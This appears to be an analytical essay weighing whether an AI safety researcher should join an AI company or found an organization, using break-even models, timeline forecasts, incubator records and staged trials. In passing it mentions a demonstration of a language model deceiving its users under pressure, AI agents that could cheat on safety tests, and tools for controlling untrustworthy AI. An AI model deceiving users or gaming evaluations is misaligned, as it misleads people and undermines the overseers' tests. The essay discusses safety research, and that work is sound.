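A founder who discusses her plans with others before starting loses a few weeks, and raising money and hiring people take months more. Those delays matter little if her work will still be useful in ten years, but if AI systems transform the world in two, the delays could prevent most of what she would have achieved.

### How much time does a founder need?

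Suppose *T* years remain in which the researcher's work can make a difference. If she joins the AI company, she spends half a year settling in and then produces one unit of useful work a year, for a total of *T* − 0.5. If she founds an organization, she spends a year and a half setting it up and then produces two units a year, for a total of 2(*T* − 1.5). Both rates exclude what her colleagues, her funder and the runner-up for the job would have done otherwise.

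The totals are equal when *T* is 2.5 years. She should take the job if she has less time than that and found the organization if she has more. If she can set up in nine months instead, the break-even point falls to one year.

More generally, if a founder produces *r* times as much per year as an employee, and founding and joining take *f* and *j* years to set up, founding breaks even with joining after (*rf* − *j*)/(*r* − 1) years. In the table, *j* stays at half a year while *r* and *f* vary.

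| Founder's yearly output, relative to the job | Break-even with 18 months of set-up | Break-even with 9 months of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6.5 years | 2 years |
| 1.5 times | 3.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 2 times | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 3 times | 2 years | 0.9 years |

If founding is twice as productive as joining, each month of delay in setting up the new organization makes the break-even point two months later, while each month of delay in starting at an existing one makes it one month earlier. Set-up time matters most when founding is only slightly more productive.

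The company might also let her start a team. If the team takes half a year to arrange and then produces 1.5 units a year, founding an organization produces more in total only after 4.5 years.

### What if she doesn't know how much time remains?

Now suppose there is an equal chance that two years or ten years remain. The last two rows show what happens if she takes the job and then founds an organization after two years, provided the world hasn't changed by then.

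| | Two years | Ten years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found now | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Join and stay | 1.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Join, then found with 18 months of set-up | 1.5 | 14.5 | 8 |
| Join, then found with 9 months of set-up | 1.5 | 16 | 8.75 |

Founding now does much better on average than staying, even though it does worse in the two-year case. Staying would be better only if the two-year case were more than 94% likely, or if both cases were equally likely and work in the two-year case mattered more than 15 times as much. But founding's average falls below 5.5 if the organization has more than a 39% chance of never producing anything.

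Joining first is a much stronger alternative. If two years at the company would give her the contacts and experience to set up her own organization in nine months, she should join first when the two-year case is more than 67% likely, or when work in that case matters more than twice as much. Many people who worry about short timelines believe something close to one of these conditions.

The model probably overstates the value of founding in the ten-year case, because it assumes her organization stays twice as productive as the job for more than eight years. But it leaves out growth, which could make the organization more than twice as productive.

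### How long does it take to get started?

Most of the evidence on set-up times comes from founders' own accounts. In *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*, a founder reports needing about nine months of full-time work to make solid progress. Legal and administrative work took only about 5% of that time, because BlueDot helped at the beginning and Impact Ops, which provides back-office services to nonprofits, handled the fiscal sponsorship, grants and contracts.

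Hobbhahn's own organization, Apollo Research, was faster. It dates its start to the end of May 2023 (Apollo Research, 2024), and by the UK's AI Safety Summit that November it had built a demonstration of a language model deceiving its users under pressure. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that it also tested OpenAI's o1 model before the public release. But Apollo already had eight researchers and engineers, some funding and a fiscal sponsor when it announced itself, so the five months to its first prominent result don't include the time it took to arrange these.

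A government can build a new organization even faster, though few founders have a government's funding. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, about a year after the government set up the taskforce that became AISI. By then it had also tested leading models and released its testing software.

Less well-connected founders can get stuck early. One pair spent their first month on a founders' agreement, a funding proposal and a system for organizing their work, and then couldn't decide which legal arrangement to use. Another founder started with about $25,000 and got US charitable status within months, but could pay only one salary.

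Finding the right founder can be harder than setting up the organization. *Incubating AI x-risk projects* describes an incubation effort that listed around 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and supported one team. The researcher already has an idea and a founder, so she skips the stages where most of those ideas were dropped.

Nine months therefore seems realistic for someone with a team and an interested funder, and 18 months for someone without them. These figures may be optimistic, since people whose organizations never got going are less likely to write about it. Funding decisions alone can take two to six months per application, according to Gooen, though Coefficient approved Tsimerman's institute in 12 days.

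A founder still isn't free to do research full time once set-up ends. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* warns that the research expert often spends much of the first year on operations instead of on work that nobody else there can do. Its author has 12 years of experience with young organizations in other sectors but is new to AI safety.

Joining can be slow too. One applicant mentioned earlier interviewed for eight months for a single job. With another half a year to settle in, joining would take 14 months, and the break-even against an 18-month set-up would fall from 2.5 years to about 22 months. This doesn't strengthen the researcher's case for founding, because she already has an offer, and slow hiring would also delay her when she recruits colleagues.

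A project can also become obsolete before the field does. *Retrospective*, an account of the failed start-up AISafety.com, attributes the failure partly to the rapid progress of language models. The founder had begun preparing to leave a software job in early 2021. For a project tied to today's models, *T* may be much shorter than the time until AI transforms the economy.

### Do small organizations act faster?

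The head of Rethink Priorities thought small organizations act faster because fewer people have to approve a decision. The AI Safety Camp organizer who opposed centralizing power thought teams of about three to seven people were often ideal. Speed was also part of Gooen's case for large organizations, where an executive can reassign staff.

Small organizations can decide faster, while large ones can staff a project faster. Suppose a large organization needs three months to approve a project and then assigns eight people to it, while an established four-person group approves it in a week. The small group finishes first if the project takes less than about 22 person-months of work. A 48-person-month project would take the small group about a year and the large organization nine months, including approval.

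That comparison assumes that eight people work twice as fast as four, which they often don't. Some research has to happen in sequence because nobody can design the second experiment before seeing the results of the first, so a large team has less of an advantage on such projects. But this only helps a small group that already exists, and the researcher would have to build hers first.

Nobody in these discussions measured how long comparable projects took at small and large AI safety organizations. The researcher could get better evidence about her own case by asking the company how long its last new safety project took to get approval, computing power and staff.

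### How soon do forecasters expect transformative AI?

The 2.5-year break-even would fall in mid-2029. Forecasts made in 2026 range from before that date to mid-century, but they are for different milestones.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median mid-2028 |
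| Anthropic staff | AI can do at least 80% of their current work | More than half expect it by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | AI could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
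| Panel of superforecasters | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel of AI experts | The same | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Kokotajlo's coding forecast comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved his median forward from late 2029. The staff figure comes from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which found that only 5% of US workers expected the same of their own jobs. Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives his own forecast alongside Kokotajlo's longer-range one. Ord says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that he still thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away.

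The panel forecasts come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events. The panel's milestone is very demanding because AI must do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AI could transform safety research long before it meets that standard in every occupation.

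People also disagree about how much AI helps now. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project assumed that the gain in coding speed from AI, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months.

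METR had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about four times. If the speed-up starts at 1.2 and we keep the five-month doubling time, coding would take about 33 months to automate. If it starts at four and doubles every 3.5 months, coding would take about nine. The large disagreement about today's speed-up therefore changes this forecast by only about two years. The assumption of steady doubling matters more, and nobody can check it in advance.

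Recent results suggest that the slower forecasters should move their dates earlier. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model that could already manage 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and experts had also underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

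I would give this record some weight, but it covers only predictions about the next year or two, and the largest disagreements are about whether progress will continue until AI can do nearly everything. Even Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by 2028. On most of these forecasts, more than 2.5 years probably remain, which favors founding over staying in the job but doesn't rule out joining first.

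### What work do short timelines favor?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that an hour of work can be worth ten times more or less depending on when someone does it. People see distant dangers less clearly, so they may spend years on the wrong risk or on a problem that later tools would make easy. Ord therefore thought most direct research should wait until the danger was closer, while training people, changing the field's direction and building a movement should come early because their benefits accumulate. He made an exception for research that must be done in many successive stages.

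At the time, Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. If less time remains now, his reasoning favors direct research over growth. That affects what kind of organization the researcher should start more than whether she should start one. Her tests could be useful within a year of the first hire, whereas a program for undergraduates might take a decade to become useful.

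Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, worked through the example of a local group that takes two years to develop good activities and two to scale up, and then runs for five years. Its members need five years to become capable researchers and spend five more doing research, which makes 19 years in total. Even a member who joined as soon as the activities were ready would not start useful research until seven years after the group began. Leong concluded that people suited to movement-building should start soon, because their deadline comes well before the one for technical research.

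Several readers thought this deadline had already passed. One said that recruiting undergraduates wouldn't matter if human-level AI were five years away, though persuading executives or experienced researchers still might. Another doubted that researchers need five years to do useful work, saying that many of the best had done so within about a year of entering the field. If that is typical, Leong's example overstates the delay, and a training organization for experienced people could still make sense.

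*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025, advises groups to favor people who can contribute within two to three years. It also tells organizers who do valuable research not to give up research time for organizing. A commenter agreed, and regretted much of the time they had spent starting an AI safety club in college because direct work turned out to have more impact.

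In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn used short timelines to argue for more organizations, and thought that even people with fairly conservative timelines should want more people working on safety immediately. This is a good argument for people without a job offer. If they would otherwise do no safety work, founding is worthwhile as long as the remaining time exceeds the set-up time. If set-up takes 18 months, they need just over 18 months, compared with 2.5 years for the researcher.

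Coefficient Giving said in its May 2026 hiring announcement that it had shifted toward creating new projects as its timelines shortened. It also reported that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to fully automate AI research within a year or two. If human work stopped mattering at that point, a project that took 18 months to set up would achieve almost nothing.

The strategy can still make sense if Coefficient shortens the set-up, which it tries to do by helping founders start quickly and on a large scale. Some projects may also matter more after AI automates research, such as outside audits of the companies that use AI this way. And if no existing organization will do the work, starting late is better than leaving it undone. Coefficient's reasoning therefore applies better to a founder it has recruited for a specific gap than to someone who still has to find money and colleagues.

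Some people go further and plan mainly for short timelines because the danger would be greater and fewer people would be working on it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, disputes this. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and argues that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on both how much the work lowers the risk and how good the future would be afterward.

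Forethought's two sets of estimates put the value of the future after avoiding a takeover 29% and 54% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. On these estimates, focusing on 2027 makes sense only for people who could reduce takeover risk by at least that much more in that scenario. Forethought thought experienced people who could start immediately might meet this condition, but funders probably wouldn't, because they would have too little time to build new projects and train people. It favored focusing on timelines of ten years or more for work on improving the future in other ways.

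The estimates are very rough. Forethought warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the ranking. Still, the advice for people who can start immediately is directly relevant to the researcher. She could be useful at the AI company within months, whereas founding an organization would make her less ready for the scenario where Forethought thinks her direct work could matter most.

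In March 2026, Ord listed founding an organization among the projects that usually do less good than quicker options over three years but can do far more over longer periods. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. He estimated that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

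Ord argued that a chance of being too late often reduces a project's value less than people expect. He gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. That loss is modest if the project would otherwise be several times better than the alternative. Ord also warned that safety work is likely to be more neglected now than later, which can be a stronger reason to favor quick projects than the risk of being too late.

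### What do AI systems change for a new organization?

AI systems that do research and office work could make founding an organization faster, though probably by less than their speed on individual tasks suggests. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

Suppose half of an 18-month set-up is tasks that AI speeds up fourfold, such as drafting proposals and writing software. The set-up then takes a little over 11 months, and the break-even against the job falls from 2.5 years to about 1.4. The other half is things like waiting for funders, negotiating access to models and persuading people to leave their jobs, which AI speeds up much less. In the case where paperwork took 5% of nine months, eliminating it would have saved about two weeks.

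Once both organizations are running, AI changes the break-even only if it raises the founder's and the employee's productivity by different factors. An employee of an AI company may gain more than the founder, through more computing power and earlier access to new models. If that reduces the founder's advantage from 2 times to 1.5 times, the break-even with an 18-month set-up rises to 3.5 years.

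A founder may gain more by hiring fewer people. If she recruits colleagues one at a time and each takes three months, a team of two starts six months sooner than a team of four. In the original model, that lowers the break-even by a year. At $200,000 per person per year, the smaller team also saves $800,000 over two years, which she can spend on computing.

She may need much of that money. One small team with a $125,000 grant spent more than half of it on computing and contractors, and the rest could cover two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. A smaller team also has fewer people to catch mistakes in the AI's work, and the project may collapse if one of them leaves.

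Surveys suggest that AI can already do a large part of many people's work but not all of it. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about a third of roughly 9,700 users of Anthropic's Claude thought AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, and another 18% put the share higher. These are opinions about what AI could do, so they are weak evidence of how many employees a safety organization could do without. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* reports that people who automate the most expect AI to take over more of their tasks in the next year.

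For an evaluation group, access to AI companies may become scarcer than staff. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would spend four months examining the company's training, testing and internal use of AI. That is only two person-years, a quarter of what the researcher's four-person project would require, but most new organizations couldn't arrange such access however much funding they had. If AI systems can run most of the tests, the researcher's main reason to join Apollo or the AI company may be the access she would have there.

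Forethought points out that hiring AI workers could eventually be much easier than hiring people. Once a system can do a job, an organization can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without searching for candidates. A two-person organization with a large grant could then do work that once needed a department, and the shortage of experienced researchers would limit it less. But the AI companies could expand their own safety work the same way, probably while paying less for computing.

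*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* expects human safety researchers to become largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote jobs. People would still have to choose what the AI systems work on and decide whether to trust their results. An organization that already had funding, access and a good reputation could start directing these systems immediately, so founding one early could be worthwhile even if its own staff finished little research first. In the two-year case, founding scores only half a unit less than joining, and being ready to direct the AI systems could easily be worth more than that. But the AI company's safety team would be ready too, and it would already have the models.

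## How can someone test the choice before committing to it?

Few people choose between a job and a new organization on impact alone. The researcher with the four-person project also has to think about her pay, her family and how well she would handle two years of uncertainty. These are good reasons to prefer one option, but they can distort her estimate of which would do more good.

### What sways the decision besides impact?

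Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that researchers in the field often get higher status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers than founders do, whereas in the wider technology industry founders have the higher status. He also thought that people who worry about AI catastrophes tend to be skeptical and cautious, and that this temperament doesn't win over investors. Kidd gave no pay figures and is a founder himself, but the pay gap is easy to believe for someone with an offer from a large AI company.

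A related barrier, according to Żurek, is that incubators and funders usually back people who already have credibility, which people in AI safety mostly earn in research posts. This keeps out capable managers with no research record and pushes good researchers into management, whether or not it suits them. Two years at the AI company might therefore help the researcher raise money later.

Other people simply want an organization of their own. They may like the title, not having a boss, or building something. Their friends may encourage them because Coefficient pays a bounty for successful founder referrals. The researcher could ask herself whether she would be glad if METR hired someone else to run her project exactly as she had planned it. If that would disappoint her, part of what she wants is to be a founder, and she shouldn't count that wish as impact.

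She may have to decide based on her savings before any of this matters. Suppose her household spends $8,000 a month and she has $60,000 saved, enough for seven and a half months. If she waits six months for a funding decision and is refused, she has six weeks to find another job. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a safer job. Someone with children or a work visa tied to an employer has even less time to wait.

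In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn wanted many more organizations but told people who already work at one to stay "in nearly all circumstances." He made an exception for someone whose agenda could occupy many more people but whose employer can't put her in a position to develop it. An employee can find out whether this exception applies to her without resigning.

### What can she learn before turning down the job?

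The easiest test is to ask existing organizations to take on the project. The researcher could propose it to the AI company, METR and Apollo in the same month. If they decline, the researcher could ask why, since the reasons matter more than the refusals.

| Reason for declining | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The tests wouldn't reveal anything useful | Revise the project or drop it |
| Another team is already doing this | Join that team |
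| Good idea, but nobody is free to manage it | A new organization would add something |
| The company wouldn't let her publish the results | The work may need independence |

Looking for co-founders can also lead to a job. One machine-learning engineer who replied to Hobbhahn had spent a year and a half on independent alignment research and received many rejections. He wrote that he would love to start an organization, described his ideas, and invited co-founders or employers to contact him. He later added that the comment had led to a good position.

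Next she should write the one-page pitch Kidd recommends, which explains how the project would reduce risk. She should show it to people who know the area, including people who considered the same idea and dropped it. She should ask each reader what they would expect to see after six months if the project were working, because that question is harder to answer with vague praise.

She should also talk to anyone working on a similar idea. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that incubates AI safety organizations, worked with Anchor Research in its first program. Anchor was building tests of whether AI agents stay safe when they run for days or weeks, and was seeking $50,000 to $200,000 in funding. Its founder could tell her which funders were interested and whether AI companies cooperated. They might also decide to work together.

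If the plan survives, she can run the trial Hobbhahn suggested, in which two to five people work together for about six months. He thought operations matter little over such a short period. A fiscal sponsor can handle the money, and *Founder Toolkit*, an online directory, lists Beacon and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among the sponsors. EA Funds' new AI fund typically gives less than $150,000, which would pay three people for six months at the low end of Hobbhahn's cost range. She should ask the AI company to postpone her start date, because the trial is much harder to reverse if the offer expires.

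Hobbhahn believed that many people would quickly join a new organization if somebody else took charge. A trial tests this because taking six months off work is a much bigger commitment than telling a friend "I'd join." The founder would also learn whether she likes managing people and whether AI companies will give a small, unknown group access to their models.

She could join an incubator before or after the trial, depending on what she lacks. Catalyze matches co-founders, so it may help someone who has nobody to run a trial with. Constellation, a Berkeley research center that houses more than 25 organizations, wants founders who have already chosen an idea and tested it on people who know the area. From January 2027 it will host three to six teams for six months, with a review around the fourth month. Each team can bring up to four people, so her whole group would fit, but it provides neither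 funding nor fiscal sponsorship. Constellation's earlier incubator lasted four months and also accepted people who were still looking for an idea.

Incorporating should come last. A founder can close the organization later, but by then employees have left other jobs to join it, funders expect the work she promised, and any investors expect a return.

### How much is a trial worth?

Suppose founding has a 30% chance of doing 20 units more good than the job and a 70% chance of doing 10 units less. Founding without a trial would do 1 unit less good than the job on average. Now suppose a trial correctly identifies 80% of good projects and wrongly approves 20% of bad ones. Someone who founds only after a good result, and otherwise takes the job, would do 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10, or 3.4, units more good on average than by simply taking the job. A trial is therefore worthwhile even if it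 means losing 2 units of work. A few weeks of conversations would take far less time from other work, so they should come first even if they are less accurate.

A six-month trial is much less useful for an unusual agenda, because even a good one may have produced no results by then. If the trial identifies only 40% of such projects, the gain falls to 1 unit, which is too little to justify the trial. The commenter who wanted two years of guaranteed funding for exploratory work also thought it much better to create a great organization slowly than a mediocre one quickly, since the mediocre one may tie up the same people.

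A funder could deal with this by promising two years of funding and using the six-month review only to check whether the team works well together. The researcher's own project doesn't need this arrangement, because her tests should find some hidden mistakes within six months if they work at all.

### Do incubators help?

Three of the four programs in the table below have published results, and all the figures come from the programs or their founders. Catalyze Impact gave its figures in a 2025 hiring announcement. Seldon Labs, which runs a for-profit accelerator for AI security companies, gave its figures while raising money for a second batch. The figures for Halcyon Futures come from its founder's profile in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*.

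| Program | What founders get | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Co-founder matching, mentors, introductions to funders | Over 200 applicants and 11 organizations; participants said the program made founding possible or sped them up by 11 months on average |
| Seldon Labs | Investment, business advice, introductions to customers | First batch raised over $10M in total |
| Constellation | Workspace, an adviser, introductions to funders | No outcome figures |
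| Halcyon Futures | Grants, investment, career advice | Over 20 organizations, which raised over $300M in two years |

The 11-month saving comes from participants' estimates of how long they would have taken without the program, which nobody can observe, and founders have reasons to speak well of an incubator that introduces them to funders. If the researcher did save that much, an 18-month set-up would take seven months. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* lists finding a co-founder first among the program's benefits, but at least seven of the 11 organizations still listed a single founder when Catalyze presented them.

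Selection is a bigger problem, because an incubator may admit people who would have succeeded anyway. Suppose 200 people apply and 20 of them would succeed without help. If the incubator admits 11 people, including eight of those 20, it can report a 73% success rate even if it teaches them nothing. In an example from outside AI safety, Baas and T.K. report that Ambitious Impact chose 38 people from more than 3,000 applications to its program for founders who donate their proceeds. A fairer test would compare the founders an incubator accepted with those it narrowly rejected, but none of the published figures are based on this comparison.

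Adding up the programs' totals would also count some successes more than once, because the same organization can appear in several programs' results. Seldon counts Lucid Computing in its first batch, while Kidd credits Halcyon with helping to launch Lucid. Luthien, which builds tools to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, went through Catalyze's program and later pitched at a Seldon Lab demo day. TamperSec, which protects AI hardware from tampering, had support from Catalyze and three other bodies.

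When a reader asked Seldon what difference it had made, one of its co-founders claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6% of the $10 million. He also said that Workshop Labs credited Seldon with the success of its funding round, and that Seldon had kept a predatory investor out of one company. These contributions could matter more than the $565,000, but they are much harder to check.

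Sources differ on how much Halcyon's organizations have raised. Granted AI, a grant directory, puts the total at more than $350 million for 20 organizations. Even at $300 million, the average would be $15 million, but if one company had raised half of that, the other 19 would average less than $8 million. Fundraising also doesn't measure how much these organizations reduce risk. Seldon lists companies drifting away from safety problems among the most likely ways its program could fail.

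Older programs seem to have produced little. When a forum user named Yanni asked how to get more AI safety companies started, Charity Entrepreneurship replied that at least four organizations had aimed to do so, and wondered why incubators hadn't produced more despite substantial funding and unused talent. Charity Entrepreneurship wasn't a neutral judge, because none of its staff considered AI the most important cause and it had turned down offers of money to work on AI.

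Habryka is skeptical of most incubators. In Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start one, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the area themselves. He made a tentative exception for Chen's new incubator, Surplus. Before applying to an incubator, the researcher should find out what its staff have built and ask a few past participants, including some whose projects closed, what they would have done otherwise.

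### What should she write down in advance?

Weak projects tend to linger, partly because founders decide whether to stop only after they are attached to the project. A prospective founder should therefore set the conditions for stopping before the trial starts. Catalyze's proposal for the *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* did something similar. One of its targets was for at least 30% of the new organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, which meant at least four of the 11. A target this specific is useful because it is easy to tell whether the program missed it.

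Her own list might look like this:

| By the end of | Continue if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | Two colleagues are working on the project full time | Take the job |
| Month 4 | An AI company or outside evaluator has agreed to try the tests | Offer the tests to METR or Apollo |
| Month 6 | The tests find hidden mistakes that existing ones miss | Publish the results and close |
| Month 9 | She has funding for another year | Close while she can still pay everyone for two months |

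At $200,000 per person per year, two months' pay for four people is about $133,000, which she would have to set aside from the start. She should also choose someone with no stake in the project to judge whether she has met each condition. For an exploratory agenda, the month-six condition could be that the team has ruled out one approach and can explain why another looks better.

None of the conditions depends on how many funders have said no. Funders rarely tell a founder that her project is bad, and they refuse good projects for many reasons, including the shortage of grantmakers that Cotra described in 2023. Habryka told Chen that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had halted its quick early grants to all advocacy groups after leading about 25 organizations to expect money. He was planning a rival way to distribute grants, but if his account is right, the halt is not evidence of the groups'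 quality, good or bad.

Suppose each funder approves 30% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, and the researcher starts out thinking her project has a 50% chance of being good. After three independent refusals, the chance is still 32%. In practice the refusals are even weaker evidence, because smaller funders sometimes follow the largest one. A specific criticism, such as a reason why an AI agent could easily cheat on her tests, should change her mind more than three refusals without explanation. She can ask funders whether they would have paid for the project if they had had more staff time, and what result would change their decision.

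She may still have to close because she runs out of money. If so, she should record that as the reason, so that the next person who considers the idea doesn't assume it failed.

### Three people with different options

A junior researcher who has just finished a fellowship wants to start a group with a friend to try a variation on a well-known method for detecting deception in AI models. Suppose the project would be worth 4 units, but there is a 60% chance that somebody else will do it equally well within a year. Her expected contribution is then 1.6 units. If two years under a good supervisor would raise her later output from 1.5 to 2 units a year, she would gain 3 units over the following six years, on top of her work in the job. She should look for a job and propose the variation to her supervisor as a first project.

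She may struggle to raise money anyway. One person who replied to Hobbhahn had done four months of full-time interpretability research, the study of how AI models work internally, and had applied to several incubators and investors without success. He thought a co-founder would have helped.

The verdict changes if she has applied for months without an offer and an experienced researcher agrees to meet her every week. The field would then lose very little from a six-month trial, because she would otherwise do no safety work. The verdict would also change if she expected AI to make human researchers obsolete within about two years, since she would have little time to use what a supervisor taught her.

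An experienced engineering manager has an offer to lead a team of six at an established safety organization, but he could instead found his own group of six. If the employer's team can start in three months and his own would take nine, he would get 126 person-months of research over two years from the job and 90 from founding. His own group's work would have to be 40% more valuable per month to match the job, before he subtracts any overhead. He should take the offer, after getting the size of the team and his authority over its agenda in writing.

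If half the team's time would go to product work with no safety benefit, only 63 useful person-months remain, and founding becomes the better choice. He should also reconsider if the runner-up would lead the team about as well, since the team would then do most of the 126 person-months of work without him. A hiring freeze would be an equally good reason to leave. If the employer has only turned down his favorite project, he should first find out why.

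A funder might ask a specialist with 15 years of experience auditing banks to build an independent body to audit AI companies. This is quite plausible now that Coefficient Giving is publicly looking for founders. She should accept in stages. She could start with a four-month planning grant and found the organization only if at least two AI companies agree in writing to give her the access she needs.

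Her case for founding is stronger than the other two because a company can't audit itself and there is real demand for audits. The Illinois audit requirement starts in January 2028, about 13 months from now. If setting up takes nine months in total, she will be ready in time. If it takes 18, she will miss the start but can still compete for later audits, since the law requires one every year.

She should decline if no company will give her access, or if METR or another evaluator would let her build the same team with equal independence. She should also ask whether the funder has approached other people. If three others are equally qualified and willing, she adds much less by accepting.

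The funder's finances could also rule it out. The OpenAI Foundation has a large stake in OpenAI, so an auditor that depended on its grants would have trouble showing that it could judge OpenAI fairly. In that case, the specialist should find another funder before she resigns from her current job.
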